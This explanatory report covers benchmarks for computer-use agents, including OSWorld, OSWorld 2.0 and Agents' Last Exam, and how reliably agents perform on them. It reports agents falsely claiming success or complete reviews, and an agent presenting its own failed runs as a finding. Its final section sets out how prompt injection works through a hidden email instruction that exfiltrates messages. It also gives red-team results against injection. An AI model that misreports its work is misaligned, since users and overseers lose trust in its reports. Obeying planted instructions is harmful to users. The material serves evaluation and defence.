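The June figures come from R&D World (2026), which collected them from the companies' own launch documents. Yutori reproduces the official leaderboard. The two results for Fable 5 differ by one percentage point, or fewer than four tasks, which is probably not a meaningful difference. The official result comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps.

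A model that beats 72.36% may still be worse with computers than an experienced user. The people in the study were college students, and Epoch AI suspects that many of the slower ones were learning unfamiliar programs as they went. It assumes that their failures came from a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks.

The old and new scores also come from different versions of OSWorld. In July 2025, XLANG Lab changed most of the instructions and checking scripts to produce OSWorld-Verified, and it had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark. Fixing a script that rejected correct work raises scores even if the models haven't improved. Such repairs can't account for a rise from 12% to 86%, but they make smaller differences between old and new scores hard to interpret.

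### What an OSWorld score measures

A high score doesn't necessarily show that a model is good with a mouse. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, such as forcing a frozen word processor to quit from the command line. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, a person would use the spreadsheet to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of code.

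Agents do take this route. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing a Python spreadsheet package even though its harness had no separate tool for running code. The review gives no count of how often this happened, so the 15% and 30% figures describe what the tasks allow, not what agents did.

Some of the score reflects how well the model guesses what the instruction means. In one task, the agent has to align the first text box on each of three slides, to the right, centre and left respectively. The instruction doesn't specify whether to move the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. A model with all the necessary skills could make a reasonable guess and still fail. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair.

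The reviewers also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, which they consider normal for an AI benchmark. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation was 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. In another, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the script checks only that the agent has zoomed out, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%. Another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, so a redesign of a hotel booking site can make one of them impossible.

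If ten per cent of OSWorld's 361 tasks are faulty, that is about 36 tasks, close to the 35 or so that the leading system fails with its score of 90.2%. These are not necessarily the same tasks, since a lax checking script can pass bad work and XLANG Lab has continued to make repairs. But with scores this high, faulty tasks could account for many of the remaining failures, and OSWorld can no longer separate the strongest agents very well.

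### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks designed to resemble whole jobs, including visa applications, insurance claims, video editing and rebuilding a mechanical part from an engineering drawing. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the original *OSWorld*. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 318 tool calls per task.

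The information an agent needs is usually spread over several places. The researchers built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, and filled them with an invented user's records, in which dates, amounts and earlier messages are consistent. About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or services. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask the user for a missing fact. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

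When the agent stops, the checking program compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most are ordinary checks on files and records. Language models judge the rest, such as whether the tone of an email is appropriate, and these judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. The researchers had two people complete each task before accepting it, then ran strong agents on it to find loopholes in the scoring.

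The tasks are realistic, but they aren't a sample of what office workers do. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after studying tutorials, documentation and online discussions. Interviews with people in the jobs yielded good tasks but cost too much to use widely. The paper treats its results for particular occupations as diagnostic rather than comprehensive.

These were the results in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps and each model at the highest reasoning setting tested:

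| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The binary score counts a task only if the agent met every checkpoint. By that measure, Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14. The same models scored about 83% and 79% on the original OSWorld.

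Like its predecessor, OSWorld 2.0 tests more than mouse work. It reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and 37% on the screen.

### Why a high partial score can go with few finished tasks

One missed checkpoint is enough to fail a task, so even a very accurate agent can finish few of them. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and the agent meets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is $p^{27}$:

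| Chance of meeting each checkpoint | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 76% |

Real checkpoints depend on each other. An agent that misreads the expenses policy will get several fields of the claim wrong, and one that reads it correctly will probably get them all right. If checkpoints were fully independent, an agent with a partial score of 54.8% would finish almost no tasks. Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of them because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

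A simple identity shows how far the agent got with the others. If $B$ is the binary score and $u$ is the average share of checkpoints met in the unfinished tasks, then

$$\text{partial score} = B + (1-B)\,u$$

For Opus 4.8, this gives $u = (0.548 - 0.206)/(1 - 0.206) \approx 0.43$. On average, it met less than half of the checkpoints in the tasks it didn't finish, so most of those tasks weren't close to complete.

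Two models can also reach the same partial score with different mixes of finished, partly finished and failed tasks. With batched actions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored about 49%, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. It also scored zero more often in a separate analysis of one run per model, on 31% of tasks compared with 19% for GPT-5.5.

The binary score is the better guide for a user who wants the agent to do a job unsupervised. An expense claim with the wrong account code will be returned even if every other field is right. The partial score is more informative when a person will take over, though they first have to find the errors. Binary scoring can be too harsh because it treats a trivial slip the same as a ruined document. The researchers looked for cases where their scripts penalised harmless formatting differences, and then loosened the check, made the instruction more specific or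 dropped the task.

The two scores differ most on long tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any longer task. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks, so the agents did a good deal of work on them without completing any.

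Short tasks weren't reliably easy for the models, though. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, the models averaged a partial score above 70% on only 11% and below 30% on 44%. An agent has trouble closing a moving pop-up, which is easy for a person, because it clicks where the pop-up was in the last screenshot. The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to whether an agent can do it.

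### Scores since June

In September, OpenAI listed partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores aren't directly comparable with June's because the test conditions differed. XLANG Lab ran the June tests on the 24 June release, while OpenAI used a revised release from 8 August and included only tasks that work without internet access. Leaving out the other tasks could have made the test easier or harder. Astra's score is almost 18 points above June's 54.8%, and some of that gain is probably real. But without a model scored under both sets of conditions, nobody can separate the models' progress from the effect of the changes to the test.

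OpenAI's table also has no binary scores, so it doesn't show how many tasks the models finished. OpenAI left the entry for Claude Fable 5.1 blank because Anthropic had tested that model with modified tasks and grading. Steel, a company that runs a leaderboard of agent benchmarks, lists the result anyway, with a warning.

| System | Partial score | Binary score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release, all 108 tasks |
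| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | not listed | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | not listed | August release, offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | August release, offline subset |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | reported by its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading |

If Fable 5.1's result held up under the official settings, the share of finished tasks would have doubled since June, but the modifications make this uncertain. Anthropic also used Opus 4.8 as the judging model, whereas XLANG Lab had used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Simular helped create the benchmark and reported the score of its own agent, Sai, which costs $15.70 per task. By the identity above, Sai and Fable 5.1 each met about 62% of the checkpoints in the tasks they didn't finish, so Fable 5.1's higher partial score came entirely from finishing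 more tasks.

Small gaps in these lists are weak evidence that one model is better than another. OpenAI reports a score of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Yutori reports 62.7% on a leaderboard that mixes different settings and includes Yutori's own model. That three-point difference is larger than the 2.4-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in OpenAI's table.

None of these scores covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest results for those models come from a different benchmark.

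### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam covers professional work more broadly, with tasks from 55 fields such as 3D animation, legal research and quantum computing. More than 300 specialists have contributed to it. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an agent may use the screen, the command line or both, and the checkers judge only the result. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that just 34% of the public tasks mainly use graphical software, so the scores measure more than whether an agent can operate a screen.

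This benchmark also has two measures that are easy to confuse, the average score and the pass rate. OpenAI listed 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra under the heading "Computer Use". Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the first version lists the same 59.3% as the model's average score and 34.2% as its pass rate on the 147 public tasks. The runs cost about $1,100, or roughly $7.50 per task. The smaller GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2% for $318, less than a third of the cost.

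A revised version has 122 public tasks. The first four rows come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and the last three come from a newer Snorkel AI list that gives only pass rates.

| Model | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 4 | 46.7% | not listed |
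| Claude Fable 5.2 | 46.9% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% | not listed |

GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 34.2% to 42.6% between the two versions of the test, although both lists show the same model in the same harness, Codex. Revising a test can change a score this much, which is another reason to be careful with the OSWorld 2.0 figures from September.

At the top of the table, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58 of 122 tasks (47.5%) and Qwen 4 passed 57 (46.7%). Because the gap is one task and the models ran in different harnesses, the table supports only the conclusion that the best agents in late 2026 pass a little under half of these tasks.

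In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks don't justify the price of a top model. Their own benchmark, GDPx, therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking where the strongest models are worth their price, but it makes GDPx less useful for estimating how much ordinary computer work agents can do.

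### Epoch AI's own office work

Benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, which excludes much of what people do at work. Epoch AI avoided this by giving models tasks from its own office and grading the results as it would an employee's work. The October round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

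In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. They count a task as ready for automation only when the work meets 100% of the requirements, and none of it did. An editor would have rejected every piece or sent it back. They also warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

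Their examples show what the missing third can contain. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the write-up could have believed it. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

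In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks. A high rank on that index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do this kind of work unaided.

The test is small and covers the work of only one research organisation, whose staff wrote and graded the tasks. It also omits a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks once a model can do them, the remaining set will always make agents look less useful than they are at that organisation.

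## Why does an agent that can do a task still fail at it?

Benchmark scores are averages, and an average doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Two agents can both score 70% if one always solves the same 70% of tasks and never the rest, while the other solves every task 70% of the time. A user can learn which tasks the first agent handles and trust it with those, but has to check every result from the second.

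### Measuring repeated attempts

Two measures tell these agents apart. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. Averaged over all tasks, the two agents get:

| Agent | Average score | pass@10 | pass^10 |
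|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | over 99.9% | 2.8% |

In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers run a task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and look at every possible group of $k$ attempts. The share of groups that contain only successes estimates pass^k:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching formula for pass@k, which is one minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Ten attempts can form 120 different groups of three. If seven of the ten succeed, 35 groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 29%. Only one group contains only failures, so pass@3 is about 99%.

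pass@k is useful when somebody can cheaply pick out the good attempt, like a programmer who tests ten versions of a function and keeps one that works. It would be a terrible measure for an agent that books flights, because nine wrong bookings and one right one would count as a success.

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at these tasks, but its pass^8 was only 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore between the two agents in the table, reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

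### Do small errors add up?

A common explanation for failures on long tasks is that small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing $N$ steps is $0.99^N$. That is 74% for 30 steps, roughly the average on OSWorld, and 4% for 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it repaired nine in ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand would leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing 318 steps would be 73%.

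Agents repair some of their mistakes. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, searched the reasoning that an agent wrote during 361 OSWorld tasks for phrases such as "different approach" and "not working". These phrases appeared in 45% of the successful runs, so the agent often changed course and still finished the task. They also appeared in 83% of the failed runs, and occurred about 26 times per failed run, compared with 3.5 times per successful one. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which explains part of the difference, but the agent evidently also noticed many problems that it couldn't fix.

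The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but they depend on each other, like the checkpoints discussed earlier. An agent that misunderstands a request can perform every later click correctly and still fail. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. With a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of finishing it, so 24% should have fallen to 6% or less. Each group had only about 25 tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the formula is still a poor guide to how much harder long tasks are.

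### What makes the same agent succeed and then fail?

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., April 2026), which tested GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3 on OSWorld tasks, with ten attempts at each. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% all ten times (pass^10), so on about 42% it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

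The team then looked for the causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring pass^3. They started with randomness in the model. A language model normally chooses each token partly by chance, but at a "temperature" of zero it always takes the most probable one. The team tried this setting on three small open models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. When the team also gave the agent the same written plan on every run, Qwen3-VL recovered to 21.9%, but UI-TARS-1.5 dropped to 16.9%.

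Some tasks still had mixed results under fixed decoding. OpenCUA succeeded on 25.9% of single attempts but solved only 18.0% of tasks on all three attempts (pass^3). The two figures would have been equal if repeated runs of each task had always had the same outcome. Some of the variation probably came from the computer, such as a page loading slightly later and changing the screenshot. The experiment didn't cover GPT-5 because OpenAI's API requires a temperature of 1 for that model.

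The other tests used three stronger models. In one, the team changed the wallpaper, pointer size, dock position, icons and time zone between runs. They describe these changes as purely cosmetic, though a time zone could conceivably matter in a task that involves dates. In another, they rewrote the instructions to make the requirements explicit. They also let agents retry up to five times after a failure, telling them either what was wrong or only that the attempt had failed.

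| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes had a statistically significant effect only on Claude. Clearer instructions helped much more, and for GPT-5 and Claude they helped about as much as up to five blind retries. Kimi benefited more from retries than from clearer instructions, and most from explanations.

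Many of the original instructions were ambiguous. GPT-5 was asked to make Times New Roman the default font and changed the default for the open document, but the grading script checked the default for all future documents. Kimi was asked to add a note to a slide and added a comment, but the script checked for speaker notes. An agent that interprets such a request differently between runs will pass some runs and fail others, even if it carries out each interpretation perfectly.

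However, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 the grading scripts when it wrote the clearer instructions, so some of the improvement comes from matching the scripts' peculiarities. One task asked for five addresses, but its script accepted exactly three, so the "clarified" instruction asked for three. That change corrects a faulty test, and we learn little from it about ambiguity. GPT-5 also made mistakes, such as turning a request to brighten an image into one to darken it, and giving away a web address that the agent was supposed to find. The team corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand.

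The explanations after a failure had the same advantage, because the language model playing the user had access to the grading information. When Claude turned off "Dim screen when inactive", as the instruction asked, the simulated user told it that the script checked a different setting and gave it the exact value. A real user wouldn't know that, and might not realise that the attempt had failed. The gains are therefore probably larger than a user could expect from answering an agent's questions, although a real user would know which font setting they meant.

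Even with clear instructions, an agent may choose a good plan on one run and a fragile one on the next. To test this, researchers wrote a plan based on an agent's earlier successes and failures, then gave it to the agent for the next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered only to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans left out important steps because it often works through code, whose effects don't always show up in screenshots.

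Newer models have since replaced all three. The best system on OSWorld averages about 90%, which leaves less room for unreliability. If its attempts at a task are independent, its pass^3 is at least 73%, the value for an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task. But its pass^10 could be anywhere from 35% to 90%, and the average alone doesn't show where.

### How long tasks go wrong

OSWorld tasks are short, so ambiguous wording can decide the result. Longer jobs also test whether an agent can retain what it has learned. *OSWorld 2.0* examined trajectories, the full records of what agents saw and did, and found that agents lost constraints the user had stated, such as a file format, and missed information that arrived while they were working. They also guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it properly. The paper concluded that these failures were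 a bigger problem than basic clicking and coding.

The expense claim mentioned earlier shows how details get lost. The user had attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wanted the costs reimbursed. One run took 493 steps:

1. At step 9, the agent reads the company's policy, which lists an account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. At step 102, it opens an Airbnb receipt that lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 fee and $247.38 in tax. The agent has to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
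3. At step 139, it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number, which appears nowhere else.
4. At step 249, it checks the travel charges against the bank's records.
5. At step 274, it writes a script that assembles the evidence into three documents.
6. At step 290, it starts filling in the form, 281 steps after reading the account codes.
7. At step 492, it submits the claim.

The claim met enough checkpoints to score 0.76, but the agent had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. It had found the information and used the right programs, but lost some details before filling in the form. The researchers attribute such losses to agents keeping these details only in their reasoning or in a compressed history.

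Agents failed in different ways at the purchasing task described earlier, in which chat messages keep changing the rules. One message reverses a decision about a camera, and another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row and included rejected requests.

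Agents can also ask for help at the right moment. In a student visa application, one agent completed nine questionnaires but stopped to ask the user before signing, because the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 and the programme required $18,000. When the user supplied a new certificate, the agent noticed that the account number and dates were suspiciously similar to those on the old one, and asked again. Weaker agents submitted the application with the evidence missing. Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks test this ability, so the results give little evidence of how often agents would ask in ordinary use.

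The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the problems in one run per task for four models, and people checked the labels. A run could have several labels.

| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result wrong in some required detail | 85% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Stopped too early or without enough checking | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
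| Kept retrying without getting closer | 56% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Drifted from the goal or lost a constraint | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 almost always stopped before it ran out of steps. But the label for stopping too early covers agents that finished the work without checking it as well as agents that abandoned it.

### Agents that report success wrongly

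An agent that stops too early often tells the user that the job is done. In Kumar and colleagues' 361 OSWorld runs, an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus failed 71 times and reported success in 64 of those failures. Six more ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent could have declared failure at any point, but it never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. A separate stage had already turned away most of the impossible tasks, which left fewer occasions to give up. But in one failed run the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported that it had finished.

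When this agent reported success, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 45% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. Both figures may be slightly too low, because anything short of full marks counted as failure and some OSWorld scripts reject correct work. The researchers found no evidence that the agent was deliberately deceiving anyone.

An agent may give a wrong report because it misread the screen, but the error is harder to explain when the agent's own record contradicts the report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and a file counted as opened if the agent had received even one line that appeared only in that file.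 Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
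| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the team had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents increased the number of complete reviews, but the incomplete ones were at least as misleading as before.

The team used only five kinds of review and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't carry over to everyday tasks. The agents also worked with files, not a screen. But in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary use. They checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

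Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. Of the claims they could classify, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, the agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Sorting out such a case took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

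Training may be part of the cause. As with the faulty checkers described earlier, a lax grader can reward a confident claim as much as finished work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and tried to correct them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Their experiment didn't directly test whether training was the cause, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

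Having a second model read the record doesn't automatically solve the problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of simulated customer-service conversations, some of which ended with the agent announcing a refund or booking that didn't exist. Even with the full task specification, no judge scored above 0.65 at distinguishing these from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, when they told it to compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports, compared with about 80% when they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

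Agents may be less likely to claim success falsely when someone else can see the result. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, where only the agent could inspect or change the records. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed, the figure was 3%. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways too, and Advani calls for tests in more settings before attributing the whole difference to the customer's check.

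## What happens when text on the screen gives the agent orders?

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote, and any of those strangers can include text meant to make it act against its user. This is called *prompt injection*, and it is possible because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same way.

### Why a model can mistake content for an order

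On every turn, the harness resends a history that contains both the user's request and the text of any web page or email the agent has opened. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool result, but the format's labels for each part are only more tokens in the same sequence.

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will treat the name as a name even if somebody has typed a command into that field. A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens, and every token can affect what it writes next. Training only makes the model less likely to follow an order in a tool result. Screenshots carry the same risk because their tokens join the same sequence.

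A rule to ignore every instruction in a tool result would break ordinary work, because web forms and error messages contain instructions. In the purchasing task described earlier, the agent was supposed to follow instructions in chat messages, and an attacker could send a message with much the same wording. The difference is whether the sender has the authority to give the instruction, and the agent usually can't verify that from the text alone.

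### One email

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates the attack with an inbox. In the agent loop, it would go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise the inbox.
2. The model calls a tool that reads the messages, and the harness returns them.
3. One message comes from an attacker. It contains a hidden sentence asking for a month of internal messages to go to an outside address.
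4. If the attack fails, the model ignores the sentence or warns the user about it. If it succeeds, the model responds with calls that forward the messages.
5. The harness runs these calls, because the user's account is allowed to forward email.
6. The model writes the summary, and the user gets what they asked for.

The harness ran valid calls and the mail server accepted them from a legitimate account, so no software malfunctioned. The attacker didn't need a password or even to know who the user was, and could send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

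How well an instruction can be hidden depends on how the message reaches the model. White letters on a white background don't show up in a screenshot, but they may appear in full if the harness passes the message to the model as text. An agent that works only from screenshots gets only what is visible, but this offers limited protection because the user may not be watching the screen.

### Three conditions for a theft

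To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The theft fails if any one of these is missing. A browser that isn't logged in to anything gives the attacker little to steal. An agent that reads only its user's own files never receives the attacker's text. An agent with no outside connection can read the hidden sentence and the private messages but can't pass them on.

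Of the three conditions, the ability to send data out is the hardest to remove, because an agent can send data by email, by typing it into a form, or by opening a web address that contains it. A browser agent that is logged in to the user's accounts therefore normally meets all three conditions. Attacks that aim to cause damage, such as deleting files or making a payment, only require the agent to read untrusted content and have permission to act.

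EchoLeak, a confirmed case from 2025, met all three conditions. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a company's email and documents. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, an attacker could use it to extract data without the user doing anything. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Security researchers found it, and Microsoft fixed it before the researchers published their findings. There is no known case of anyone using it to steal data.

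Similar weaknesses seem to be common. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers a review of 100 agents in use. Only 11 withstood a single hostile document, and coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed.

### How testers measure resistance

A test scenario has an ordinary task, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful outcome that a program can check for, such as an email to the wrong address. An attempt is one run of the agent against one version of the attack. Testers report the share of attempts that succeed, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, or both. The second figure is like pass@k for the attacker, since one success is enough.

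The success rates per attempt and per scenario can give very different impressions of the same result. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios against Claude Fable 5. About 70 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (2.5%), but they were spread over six of the 14 scenarios (43%). If every attempt had had the same 2.5% chance, the attacker would have succeeded in almost every scenario. The attacker failed in eight, so the model was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

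The result also depends on the attacker. A fixed list of known attacks is easy to rerun, but Anthropic warns that it can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and fail against new ones. An adaptive attacker changes its text in response to what the model does. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated adaptive attacker called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers.

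Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Shade can practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with each failed attempt. But in the coding tests, Shade couldn't adapt to the new models' particular weaknesses, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones.

### Results for computer use and browsing

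The figures below are for models that reason before acting. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The browser test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Computer use | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
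| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 | 0.28%, 2 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50%, 6 of 14 | 1.93%, 5 of 14 | 6.04%, 18 of 110 | 0.09%, 1 of 110 |

Probes are programs that classify each tool result before the model acts on it, flagging anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. Cowork always has the probes on, so users never get the version without safeguards.

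These results are much better than those from earlier in the year. VentureBeat reported in February that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those rates would correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, compared with 2 of 14 for Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough because the attackers may not have been identical.

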